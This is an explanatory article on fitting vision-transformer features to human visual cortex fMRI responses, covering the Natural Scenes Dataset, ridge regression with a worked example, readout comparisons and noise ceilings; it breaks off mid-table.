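# Predicting human visual cortex from vision transformers: which regions fit best and how much people differ

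## What an encoding model of the visual cortex is

An encoding model of the visual cortex is a formula that takes an image and predicts how strongly each small piece of a person's visual cortex responds to it. The visual cortex is the part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that handles sight. Allen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset* that it makes up roughly a third of the human cortex. To build a model, researchers show someone thousands of photographs in a brain scanner and run the same photographs through an already trained artificial neural network. They then fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activations to the measured responses and test it on photographs they left out of the fitting. Researchers often call a good match "brain alignment", which is unrelated to whether an AI system pursues the goals people want.

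Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, write the formula for a whole region at once. For a single piece of cortex v and an image x it comes to

ŷ_v(x) = w_v · z(x) + b_v

Here z(x) is the long list of numbers, called features, that the network computes for the image, w_v holds one weight for each feature, and b_v is a constant. Researchers normally leave the network (the backbone) unchanged and fit only the weights and the constant, usually by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

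Decoding goes in the opposite direction. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a mapping from brain activity to the stimulus or, more often, to some representation of the stimulus. The reconstructions of viewed pictures that appear in the news come from decoders. A decoder can pool signals from all over the cortex, which makes it hard to tell which parts its output depends on. An encoding model makes a separate prediction for each piece of cortex, and each prediction gets its own score, so it can show which regions a network fits best.

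The approach took its present shape between 2014 and 2017. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues and, separately, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reported that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, could partly explain responses in higher visual cortex after being trained to name objects. In *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision* (2016), Wen, Shi and colleagues scanned three people for 11.5 hours each while they watched film clips. One such network, AlexNet, predicted responses across nearly the whole visual cortex.

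### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Turner (2016) explains the mechanism in *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*. Active neurons draw more oxygen from nearby capillaries, but they also release substances, such as nitric oxide, that widen the local vessels. The extra blood flow normally more than replaces the oxygen used, so blood near active tissue becomes richer in oxygen. The scanner can detect this change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. The resulting signal is called the blood oxygenation level-dependent (BOLD) signal. It trails neural activity by a few seconds, and a typical whole-brain image takes one to four seconds to acquire, so fMRI is good at showing where activity occurs but poor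 at showing when.

It is harder to say which neural activity the signal tracks. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, describes experiments in monkeys that combined fMRI with electrodes. In some cases the neurons had stopped firing entirely, but the local electrical fields still changed with the stimulus and the blood response was as strong as before. He concludes that the signal reflects the input to a patch of cortex and the processing inside it more than the output its neurons send on. The signal may also fail to distinguish excitation from inhibition, and its size doesn't compare cleanly between regions. The problem of size matters less for encoding models, because the correlation between predicted and measured responses depends on whether they rise and fall together from image to image, not on how large they are. Because of the other problems, a good score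 for a region shows that the model predicts its blood signal, but is only indirect evidence about its neurons.

The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small cubes called voxels and yields one number per voxel per scan. In the dataset behind most of this work a voxel is 1.8 mm on a side, a little under six cubic millimetres of tissue. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives "a million or so" brain cells per voxel without naming a voxel size. Turner's figures allow a rough check. A cube 0.3 mm on a side, he writes, contains no more than a few thousand pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A 1.8 mm cube has 216 times that volume, which gives an upper figure of several hundred thousand pyramidal neurons, before one counts the other cell types. All of them feed into one number. Two populations with quite different preferences can share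 a voxel, and a model that predicted the voxel perfectly would still leave open what either of them does. (Some studies first project the voxels onto a surface map of the cortex, and then speak of vertices, the points of that map.)

A model's target is usually a response estimate, or beta: one number for how strongly one voxel responded to one showing of one image. Getting that number out of the raw signal is a statistical job in its own right. In the experiment that Allen and colleagues ran, a new image came every four seconds, while the blood response to a single image unfolds over more than ten, so the responses pile up on one another. They separated them with a general linear model, which treats the signal as a sum of overlapping responses and solves for the size of each. They produced three versions:

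- b1 assumes that the blood response has the same shape in every voxel.
- b2 chooses the best-fitting shape for each voxel from a library of 20.
- b3 chooses a shape in the same way, then strips out patterns of noise that it estimates from the data, and uses ridge regression to steady the estimates of neighbouring trials.

Voxel reliability rose steeply from b1 to b3. Two studies of the same scans can therefore use prediction targets of quite different quality, so comparing their scores requires knowing which version each one used.

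### From V1 to the body area

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, at the back of the head, and pass on to V2, V3 and hV4 (human V4). Each of these areas contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring parts of the cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. V1 responds to simple local features, such as an edge at a particular angle, and the later areas respond to more complicated combinations of features.

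A special scan finds the borders between visual areas. Allen and colleagues had participants stare at a central dot while bars, wedges and rings filled with a colourful moving texture travelled across the screen. Researchers can use the timing of each voxel's response to work out its population receptive field, the part of the visual field that drives it. The border between two areas lies where the map of these receptive fields across the cortex reverses direction.

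Further forward, the layout of the visual field matters less and the kind of thing in view matters more. The regions that come up again and again in the encoding literature are these:

| Region | Responds more to | Rough position |
|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Bodies and body parts | Outer side of the brain, towards the back |
| Fusiform body area (FBA) | Bodies | Underside, on the fusiform gyrus |
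| Occipital face area (OFA) | Faces | Towards the back, low down |
| Fusiform face area (FFA) | Faces | Underside, close to FBA |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Scenes and buildings | Underside, nearer the midline |
| Occipital place area (OPA) | Scenes and buildings | Outer side, higher up and towards the back |
| Retrosplenial cortex (RSC) | Scenes and buildings | Inner face of each hemisphere |
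| Word-selective regions | Written words | Underside, mostly on the left |

Anatomical landmarks don't mark these regions exactly, so researchers find them in each person with a localiser, a short separate scan that contrasts categories of picture. Allen and colleagues used ten categories: words, numbers, bodies, limbs, adult faces, child faces, corridors, houses, cars and musical instruments. Eight greyscale pictures from one category appeared in each four-second trial, and participants pressed a button whenever a background appeared without a picture. A face region is roughly the cluster of voxels in the expected part of the cortex that responds reliably more to faces than to the other categories. Researchers choose the threshold for this difference, and a stricter threshold gives a smaller, more selective region.

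Downing, Jiang and colleagues (2001) first described EBA in *A cortical area selective for visual processing of the human body*. They found that this region, on the outer side of the right hemisphere roughly behind the ear, responded more to body parts than to parts of objects, and more strongly still to whole bodies. The preference held for line drawings as well as photographs. MIT News reported that the region responded strongly to stick figures of people, but much less to similar figures rearranged so that they no longer had a human shape. Pictures of mammals produced a moderate response, and a human face produced no more response than an inanimate object. Downing, Chan and colleagues (2006), in *Domain specificity in visual cortex*, showed 12 people scenes and 19 categories of object and again found EBA selective for bodies.

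There is little doubt that EBA exists, but its boundaries are uncertain. Smekal, Beckers and colleagues (2026), in *From localization to distribution*, reviewed more than 200 articles and found that the measured location of EBA can shift a good deal with the localiser pictures, the task and the participants. Many of the studies report stronger responses to moving bodies than to still ones. The review also describes a neighbouring region, active when people move their own limbs, that overlaps EBA by only 19 percent and that earlier work may have mistaken for it. Different papers may therefore use the name EBA for different tissue, and a localiser of still greyscale photographs, like the one Allen and colleagues used, gives one of several possible outlines.

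### How a vision transformer turns an image into numbers

Recent studies often take their features from a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2020. A ViT first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from an image of 224 by 224. It multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch token, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. Many ViTs also have an extra vector, the CLS token, that belongs to no patch and summarizes the whole image.

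The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the widely used "base" size. Each layer updates every token in two steps. The first is attention, which lets tokens exchange information. From each token i the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, each by multiplying the token by a learned matrix. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

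where d is the length of the key vectors and m runs over all the tokens. The layer adds the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j to token i. (In practice several such computations run side by side.) A patch that contains a hand can in this way take in information from the patch that contains the shoulder, however far apart they are, whereas a convolutional filter reaches only its near neighbours. In the second step a small network transforms each token separately.

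Researchers can read out the tokens after any layer. In the base-size model each token has 768 entries, so 197 tokens come to about 151,000 numbers per image per layer, far more than the number of photographs anyone has viewed in a scanner. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) shows that AlexNet's early layers correspond best to the early visual areas and its late layers to V4 and beyond. The pattern is weaker in many later networks. Across 29 networks, those that recognized objects better tended to have layers that matched the brain's sequence of areas less well (r = −0.73), so researchers can't assume that layer 3 of a modern network corresponds best to V2.

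Two ViTs with the same architecture can produce very different features if they are trained differently. Four training methods dominate the encoding studies. The oldest uses images that people have labeled by category, and the network learns to predict the label. Masked-image reconstruction, used by the masked autoencoder (MAE), needs no labels. It hides most of an image's patches, typically three quarters, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels.

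Self-distillation, which Meta used to train DINOv2 and DINOv3, also needs no labels. It feeds different crops of one image to two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs from the web, so that each image's vector is similar to its own caption's vector but not to those of other captions. Gokce and colleagues compared over 600 models and found that ViTs match the brain worse than convolutional networks when trained on few images, but that the gap narrows as the training set grows.

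### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Most of the results on human visual cortex rest on one set of recordings, the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which Allen and colleagues collected at the University of Minnesota. They scanned eight people about once a week for most of a year, using a scanner with a 7-tesla magnetic field (hospital scanners mostly run at 1.5 or 3). Each person was meant to see 10,000 photographs three times each over 40 sessions. Of these, 9,000 would be shown only to that person and 1,000 would be shown to all eight, for a total of 73,000 photographs.

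Each photograph stayed up for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, while the participant looked at a central dot and pressed a button to say whether the picture had appeared before. The task kept people awake and attentive, but it also meant that the data reflected memory. Responses to pictures that participants correctly recognised as old differed from responses to new ones over a wide area of cortex, and a model that receives only the image can't predict that difference.

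Subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7 completed all 40 sessions, but subjects 3 and 6 stopped at 32 and subjects 4 and 8 at 30, because of summer absences and because the university retired the scanner in November 2019. The eight subjects completed 213,000 trials in total and saw 70,566 distinct images. Only 515 of the 1,000 shared photographs were shown three times to all eight subjects, so a fair comparison between subjects that needs identical pictures and equal repetition can use only those.

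Studies handle the gap differently. For instance, *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* keeps only the four people who finished, which gives more data per person but halves an already small group.

The eight were not a random sample either. Allen and colleagues gave 14 candidates a trial scan, ranked them by signal strength, head movement and attention to the task, and invited the top eight, all aged 19 to 32. They say they cared more about data quality than about representing the population. The eight still differ. Subject 8, for example, moved more than the others and has a noisier signal.

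The photographs come from COCO, a public collection that computer-vision researchers had already annotated with object outlines and captions. They show everyday scenes, cropped to a square. At least 90 percent of each participant's images contain two or more of the collection's 80 object categories, so a body seldom appears alone. People are also over-represented, as they are in COCO itself. The images therefore gave body-responsive regions such as EBA a lot to respond to, which is relevant to interpreting a high rank for EBA.

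Allen and colleagues fitted their own models on the 9,000 images unique to each participant and tested them on the shared images. This split lets every participant's model be tested on the same images.

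## Fitting the model, from image features to voxel responses

To fit an encoding model, researchers run the images through the frozen backbone, choose a layer and a set of tokens, and shrink the features. They then set some images aside, fit one set of weights per voxel, choose the size of the penalty, and predict the responses to the held-out images. These choices change the score a good deal. In *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025) changed only how they turned features into predictions, keeping the person, scans and backbone the same, and the score ranged from 0.38 to 0.60.

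### Choosing tokens and a layer

Because the backbone stays frozen, researchers need to run each image through it only once and can reuse the stored activations for every voxel.

The CLS token takes the least storage, at 768 numbers per image in a base-size ViT. With some 9,000 training images, a regression on 768 features is quick and stable. But the CLS token loses most of the information about where things are in the image, and a V1 voxel's response depends on that information. Averaging the patch tokens has the same drawback.

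Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, to measure how much accuracy is lost without separate patch tokens. With DINOv2 features, the CLS token, the average patch token and the two combined all reached peak correlations of about 0.48 to 0.51, while the CLS token plus every separate patch token reached about 0.66. These peaks came within 150 milliseconds of the image appearing, when early visual areas dominate the signal, so the gap may be smaller for a region like EBA. Gokce and colleagues also found a gap with fMRI. On NSD, two readouts that first average the patch tokens both scored about 0.62, against 0.69 for ridge regression on the full set of tokens (correlations divided by the noise ceiling).

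Keeping every token takes a lot of computation, but researchers sometimes know enough to keep only a few. In *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models*, Gözükara, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used existing recordings of people watching a film and moving their eyes freely. They kept only the features at the spot where each viewer was looking, which cut the number of features from 164,864 to 1,472, and their models performed as well as models with the full set. Gaze can't be used to select features in this way for NSD, because its participants stared at a central dot.

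Adeli and colleagues' main models use the last layer of the backbone for every region. This means no region's score can benefit from a lucky choice of layer, but it puts early visual areas at a disadvantage, because earlier layers tend to predict them better. When Adeli and colleagues combined models fitted to several layers, subject 1's score rose from 0.63 to 0.65, and the gain came entirely from early visual areas.

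Gokce and colleagues choose one layer per region instead. They score every layer by five-fold cross-validation, predicting responses to each fifth of the training images from a model fitted on the other four and averaging the results. For each region they then keep the layer with the best average score across people. The preferred layers look fairly stable. Layer rankings on NSD and on THINGS, a separate fMRI dataset of object photographs, correlated at 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the level of the visual hierarchy. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026), a study of responses to video, chooses a layer separately for each region of each person. This allows for differences between people but bases each choice on less data.

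### Shrinking the features

All the tokens of one layer come to about 151,000 features per image. There are three common ways to deal with this many.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums of them, chosen to keep as much as possible of the variation between images. Researchers can fix the number of components in advance, at 300 for example, or choose it from the data. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) keeps enough components to capture 99 percent of the variance. With a few hundred components and thousands of images, the regression is small and stable. However, PCA ranks components by how much they vary in the network, regardless of how well they predict voxel responses, so it may discard useful ones. Baghel and colleagues tested the number of components for EEG and found that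 the score levelled off well before 2,000 for six of their eight networks, which suggests that 300 can be too few when the goal is the highest score.

Random projection multiplies the features by a fixed matrix of random numbers. (In the sparse version most entries are zero, which makes the multiplication cheap.) This sounds reckless, but the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the distances between N images survive to within a fraction ε if the number of projected dimensions d satisfies

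d ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* used 6,004 dimensions, the number the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives for its 1,102 clips at ε = 0.1. For 10,000 NSD images, the lemma would give about 7,900. But it concerns distances, not prediction scores. Gokce and colleagues varied the number of dimensions for a small ViT and needed about 30,000 to 50,000 to match the score from the full features. Random projection also has the advantage that it isn't fitted to the images, so it can't carry information from the test images into the fit.

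The third way is to keep all the features and rely on the penalty to limit overfitting. The algebra of ridge regression shows why this is less wasteful than it sounds.

### Splitting the images

Researchers must hold some images back for testing, because a model with more weights than training images can fit its training data perfectly and still fail to predict responses to new images. NSD has two popular test sets.

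One test set is the shared images, which Allen and colleagues used to test their own models. Gokce and colleagues use it too. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) also uses it, leaving 8,302 to 9,000 training images per person. The shared set suits comparisons between people, but it is small and public. Laboratories have compared models on the same thousand photographs for several years, so some of the field's design choices have probably adapted to them.

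The other test set, used by Adeli and colleagues, is the last three scanning sessions. It comes from the 2023 Algonauts challenge, a public competition to predict NSD responses. The organizers held these sessions back so that no competitor could tune a model on them, and predicting later responses from earlier ones is closer to how people would use such a model. But most of the images in those sessions were shown to only one person, so the test images differ between people. More of the images were also repeats by the end of the experiment, and participants' memory of them affects the responses.

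### Ridge regression, with a small example

Suppose there are n training images and p features. Put the features in a matrix Z with one row per image, and put one voxel's responses in a list y. Subtract the mean from each feature and from the responses, so that the constant b drops out. Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimize

‖y − Zw‖² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, summed over the training images. The second is the penalty, the sum of the squared weights times a number α that the researcher sets. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one line:

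w = (ZᵀZ + αI)⁻¹ Zᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix. Without α, this is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when p exceeds n. With any α above zero the solution is unique. It also has a second form,

w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + αI)⁻¹y

in which the matrix to invert has one row per image instead of one per feature. With 9,000 images and 151,000 features, that is a 9,000 by 9,000 matrix, which a computer handles easily. It doesn't depend on the voxel either, so one inversion serves every voxel that uses the same α. This is why keeping all the features is feasible.

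An example with four images, two features and one voxel shows what the penalty does. Suppose the voxel's true response is the sum of the two features, so the correct weights are both 1. Noise raises the measured response to image 1 by 2 and lowers the response to image 2 by 2.

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
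| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

ZᵀZ has 10 on the diagonal and 8 off it, and Zᵀy is (20, 16). With α = 0, the weights are 2 and 0. The fit puts all the weight on feature 1 because that feature happened to be higher in the image where the noise was positive. With α = 2, the diagonal becomes 12 and the weights are 1.4 and 0.4, which is closer to the true weights. With α = 18, the first weight shrinks to 0.6 and the second stays at 0.4.

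Now take a new image with features 1 and 3, whose true response is 4.

| α | Weights | Squared error on the four training images | Squared error leaving one image out | Prediction for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0, 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.4 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 0.6, 0.4 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 1.8 |

Training error is always lowest with no penalty, but the moderate penalty gives the best prediction for the new image. The penalty helps when the training data contain little information about an image's combination of features. It doesn't help for every image. If both features equal 2, the unpenalized weights predict the correct response, 4, and the moderate penalty gives 3.6.

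In the example, the two features nearly always rise and fall together, so the training images determine the sum of their weights much more precisely than the difference. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized estimate of each by λ/(λ + α), where λ measures how much the training images vary in the corresponding direction in feature space. λ is 18 for the sum and 2 for the difference, so with α = 2 the sum keeps 90 percent of its value and the difference keeps half.

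PCA with one component treats the same two directions more severely, keeping the sum whole and discarding the difference. In this example it gives the correct weights, exactly 1 and 1, but only because the voxel responds to the sum. If the voxel responded to the difference, PCA would discard the only useful information. Ridge regression keeps some of both directions, which usually works better when there are thousands of features and voxels respond to different combinations of them. Adeli and colleagues found that ridge on all tokens beat regression on principal components, 0.56 to 0.52.

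### Choosing the penalty

We can't use training error to choose α, because it is always lowest at α = 0. The usual alternative is leave-one-out error, shown in its own column in the example. We fit the weights on three images, predict the fourth, repeat this for each image, and add up the squared errors. The sum is lowest at α = 2. Ridge regression doesn't require refitting the model n times, because the left-out error for image i equals its error when the model is fitted to all n images, divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the i-th diagonal entry of Z(ZᵀZ + αI)⁻¹Zᵀ.

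*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* uses this method to choose among 20 values of α spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Gözükara and colleagues tried 10 values from 0.1 to 100,000,000 and made sure that the best was never the highest they tested. This check is useful because, when the best value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie beyond it. Choosing a separate α for each voxel would allow a heavier penalty for noisy voxels, but each choice would depend on one voxel's noisy data. Gokce and colleagues choose one value per person and region in their fine-tuning experiments.

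Too weak a penalty is easy to spot because the model fits its training images almost perfectly but does much worse on held-out ones, and raising α improves the held-out score. Too strong a penalty pulls every prediction towards the voxel's average response. Scoring by correlation can miss this because correlation ignores the scale of the predictions.

Some pipelines use no penalty. Baghel and colleagues fit ordinary least squares, which is safe enough with 16,540 training images and only 3,000 components.

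### When test images leak into the fit

A model can look better than it is if the test images have influenced the fit. Several mistakes can cause this without producing an error message or an implausible score.

The worst mistake in splitting the data is to put repeats of one image in both the training and test sets. NSD showed most images three times. If a researcher divides the individual trials at random and keeps a tenth for testing, about 99 percent of the test trials show a picture that also appears in the training data. A flexible readout can partly memorize the brain's responses to those pictures during fitting, which inflates its test score. The score then falls when the researcher regroups the trials by image and fits again. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) guards against this by dividing the data by image before any preprocessing. Splitting by scanning session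 can cause the same problem, since a photograph shown in the last sessions may also have appeared earlier.

Picking the layer on the test images also inflates its score, but by less. Suppose all 12 layers of a network predict a region equally well and each measured score carries an independent random error of 0.01. The best of the 12 will then look about 0.016 better than it is. Real layers share the same test images, so their errors tend to move together and the inflation is smaller, but many published differences between models are no larger than this. Gokce and colleagues and *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* both avoid the problem by choosing the layer on the training images alone.

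Fitting the principal components on the test images as well as the training images is the mildest of these errors. PCA doesn't use the brain responses, so it can't overfit to them, but it does tailor the components to the test images. A researcher can measure the effect by refitting the components on the training images only and comparing the scores. Baghel and colleagues use only the training images to fit the components, then project the test images onto them.

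### Five ways to read out the same features

Ridge regression on all tokens treats each feature at each position as a separate input and doesn't use the fact that the features form a map of the image. Adeli and colleagues asked whether a readout that uses the map could do better with fewer weights. They took the four NSD participants who finished every session, averaged the responses to repeated images, and used DINOv2 features to predict responses at about 15,000 vertices in each hemisphere.

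Their own readout uses the attention step from transformers. Each region has its own learned query, and each patch has a key that combines its content with its position. The readout computes patch weights with the same formula as a ViT, then takes a weighted sum of the patch tokens. After one further small transformation, a linear map turns this sum into predictions for all the vertices in the region. If a face appears on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, a face region can draw on the left patches in the first and the right patches in the second.

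The readouts differ in how they weight the patches. With a fixed spatial map, each region applies one learned set of weights to every image. With the CLS token, every region gets the same summary. The scores below are subject 1's squared correlations divided by the noise ceiling, averaged over vertices.

| Readout | Weights (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on all tokens | about 900 | 0.56 |
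| Regression on the CLS token | about 22 | 0.38 |
| Regression on principal components | about 22 | 0.52 |
| Fixed spatial map per region | about 23 | 0.49 |
| Attention, one query per region | about 28 | 0.60 |
| Attention, one query per vertex | about 50 | 0.63 |

Attention with region queries also scored highest of these region-level readouts in the other three people. Its advantage over ridge regression came from the regions that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. Early visual areas gained little, because one query has to serve a whole region, while each vertex in V1 or V2 responds to its own small part of the image. Giving every vertex its own query raised the score further, from 0.60 to 0.63, with almost all of the gain in early visual areas. The higher regions barely changed, so one query per region seems to be enough for them.

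Adeli and colleagues also inspected the attention weights, using object detectors to label the pixels that received the most attention. For subject 1's EBA, 61 percent of these pixels fell on bodies and 36 percent on faces. For one part of the fusiform face area, 79 percent fell on faces. The query for a part of V2 in the left hemisphere attended most to the lower right of every image, whatever was there, which is the part of the visual field that this piece of cortex gets its input from.

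One objection to readouts like this is that they can do some of the computing themselves, so a high score may reflect the readout more than the backbone. A linear readout tests whether the information is already present in the backbone in a simple form, which is why Gokce and colleagues prefer ridge regression for their main comparisons. Adeli and colleagues reply that their readout leaves the order of the backbones unchanged. For subject 1, DINOv2 beat CLIP, and CLIP beat ResNet50, a convolutional network, with both ridge regression (0.56, 0.51 and 0.49) and attention (0.60, 0.53 and 0.52). This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only three backbones.

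The advantage of attention in the table also doesn't hold in every comparison. When Gokce and colleagues fitted an attention readout to each NSD participant separately, it scored slightly below ridge regression, at 0.678 against 0.693 (correlations divided by the ceiling). It scored higher, at 0.724, only when all the participants shared its attention step. Their attention readout has a different design, and their ridge models use the best layer for each region instead of the last layer for all, so the two results don't contradict each other outright, but they show that the gap between 0.56 and 0.60 depends on details of the comparison.

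### Nonlinear and continuous-space readouts

Other recent readouts allow the last step to be nonlinear. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, built two small networks on top of CLIP features, identical except that one contained nonlinear steps. On NSD, the two networks predicted nearly the same voxels about equally well, and their scores correlated across voxels in every region tested, with the lowest correlation, 0.82, in V1. The researchers conclude that the deep features already contain most of the nonlinearity needed for the prediction, so a linear readout loses little. They used only CLIP's final summary of the image, so their results don't show whether a nonlinear readout would gain more from the separate patches.

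*Coarse-to-fine Hierarchical Architecture with Sequential Mamba for Brain Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its two-stage nonlinear model, CHASMBrain, reaches an average correlation of 0.429 on NSD and beats both ridge regression and linear readouts of individual DINOv2 layers.

Ordinary readouts have a separate output for each voxel and ignore which voxels are neighbours. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels*, instead use a model that takes the image and a position in the brain, given as three coordinates in a standard brain template, and predicts the response at that position. Its predictions for nearby points are therefore similar unless it learns differences from the data. With about 9,000 training images, it reached a correlation of 0.358 for the median voxel, compared with 0.323 for a linear readout. The linear readout is a weak baseline because it uses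 only CLIP's 512-number summary of the image.

The benefit is clearer when images are scarce. With 200 training images, Chen and colleagues' model did better than the baselines with more than 800. To find out why, they shuffled the voxels' coordinates so that neighbouring voxels no longer had neighbouring coordinates. With few training images, shuffling sharply reduced accuracy, which is good evidence that the model's advantage comes from the smoothness of brain responses.

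### How many images it takes

Adeli and colleagues trained their region-query readout on subsets of subject 1's images:

| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| 550 | 0.41 |
| 1,100 | 0.46 |
| 2,200 | 0.51 |
| 4,400 | 0.56 |
| 8,800 | 0.60 |

Each doubling of the training set adds 0.04 or 0.05. Attention trained on 4,400 images matches ridge regression trained on all 8,800, so switching from ridge regression to attention helps about as much as doubling the scanning. Chen and colleagues equate 800 images with about 160 minutes in the scanner. At that rate, 550 images take just under two hours and 8,800 take about 29 hours.

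Gokce and colleagues found the same pattern with ridge regression on several kinds of brain recording: the score rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of images. Of everything they varied, including the size of the backbone and the amount of data used to train it, the number of images for fitting the readout had the largest effect. A straight line can't continue for ever, since no model can predict more than all of the predictable signal. They therefore fitted a curve that flattens out,

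S(F) = E − A·F^(−c)

where F is the number of images, E is the level at which the score would stop rising, and A and c are constants that they estimate from the data. For NSD, E came to about 0.8, compared with the 0.69 that ridge regression reaches now. They suggest that a more expressive readout might do more for NSD than more images would. The estimate of 0.8 reaches well beyond the data, because no one has shown a person many more than 10,000 images in this experiment.

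Published scores are hard to compare unless the models had similar numbers of training images, because going from 4,400 to 8,800 images changes the score more than switching between many of the backbones that researchers test.

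## Scoring the predictions against the noise in the data

Two papers can report different scores for identical predictions. Gokce and colleagues report a correlation divided by the noise ceiling, while Adeli and colleagues square the correlation before dividing. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, use a different measure of fit, R². To compare these scores, a reader needs to know what each one measures and how far noise in the scans limits it.

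### Correlation and R²

Take one voxel and a set of held-out images. Let y_i be the measured response to image i, p_i the predicted response, and ȳ and p̄ their averages. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(y_i − ȳ)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ(y_i − ȳ)² · Σ(p_i − p̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when predictions and responses rise and fall together. R² compares the model's errors with those of a very simple rival that predicts the average response for every image:

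R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − p_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, predictions no better than the average give 0, and worse ones give a negative number.

Suppose the measured responses to four images, relative to the voxel's average, are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a model predicts −3, 1, −1 and 3. The table compares these predictions with three altered versions.

| Predictions | Values | r | R² |
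|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3, 1, −1, 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Shrunk by a fifth | −2.4, 0.8, −0.8, 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Doubled | −6, 2, −2, 6 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Raised by 2 | −1, 3, 1, 5 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The correlation is the same in every row, because r ignores the scale and offset of the predictions. R² penalizes both. In general,

R² = r² − (r − k)² − (d/σ)²

where k is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the responses, d is the gap between the average prediction and the average response, and σ is the standard deviation of the responses. R² therefore never exceeds r². The two are equal only when the predictions have the right average and a spread r times that of the responses, as in the second row.

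Offsets can arise when a voxel's responses drift from one scanning session to the next. Allen and colleagues suggest z-scoring each voxel within each session (subtracting the session's mean and dividing by its standard deviation), and Gokce and colleagues do this. Predictions can also have the wrong scale if the ridge penalty is too strong.

Adeli and colleagues call their score, r² divided by the ceiling, the fraction of explained variance. Strictly, it is the fraction the predictions would explain after the best possible rescaling and shift. Squaring removes the sign, so r = −0.2 counts the same as r = 0.2.

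### Why a perfect model can't reach 1

If someone sees the same photograph twice, a voxel gives two different responses. The head moves, the heartbeat changes the blood signal, the scanner adds electrical noise, and the neurons' own activity varies. A model that receives only the image makes the same prediction both times, so it can't match both responses exactly.

Allen and colleagues treat each response as a signal plus noise. They assume that the image alone determines the signal, that the signal varies across images in a bell curve, and that the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero. Call the variance of the signal across images σ_S² and the variance of the noise σ_N². Averaging n showings of each image leaves the signal as it is and divides the noise variance by n. The share of variance that comes from the signal is then

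ceiling = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_N²/n)

Dividing top and bottom by σ_N², and writing s for the signal-to-noise ratio σ_S/σ_N, gives

ceiling = s² / (s² + 1/n)

*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) proves that no model can do better, without needing the bell curves. The best possible prediction is the signal itself, or a rescaled copy of it. Its covariance with the measured response is σ_S², because the noise is unrelated to the signal. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

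highest possible r = σ_S / √(σ_S² + σ_N²/n)

The noise ceiling limits the share of variance a model can explain. The limit on the correlation between its predictions and the data is the square root of that ceiling, which is higher.

To estimate s for a voxel, Allen and colleagues z-score its responses within each session, so that their total variance is 1. They then take the variance of the three responses to each image and average it over all the images, which gives the noise variance. The signal variance is 1 minus the noise variance, or zero if that difference is negative. If the noise variance is 0.61, the signal variance is 0.39, s² is 0.39/0.61 = 0.64, and s is 0.8. Three responses give only a rough estimate of the noise for any one image, but averaging over thousands of images makes the estimate more precise. Allen and colleagues release s for every voxel as ncsnr.

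The table gives the ceiling for three values of s.

| s | One showing | Three showings | Twelve showings | Highest r, three showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
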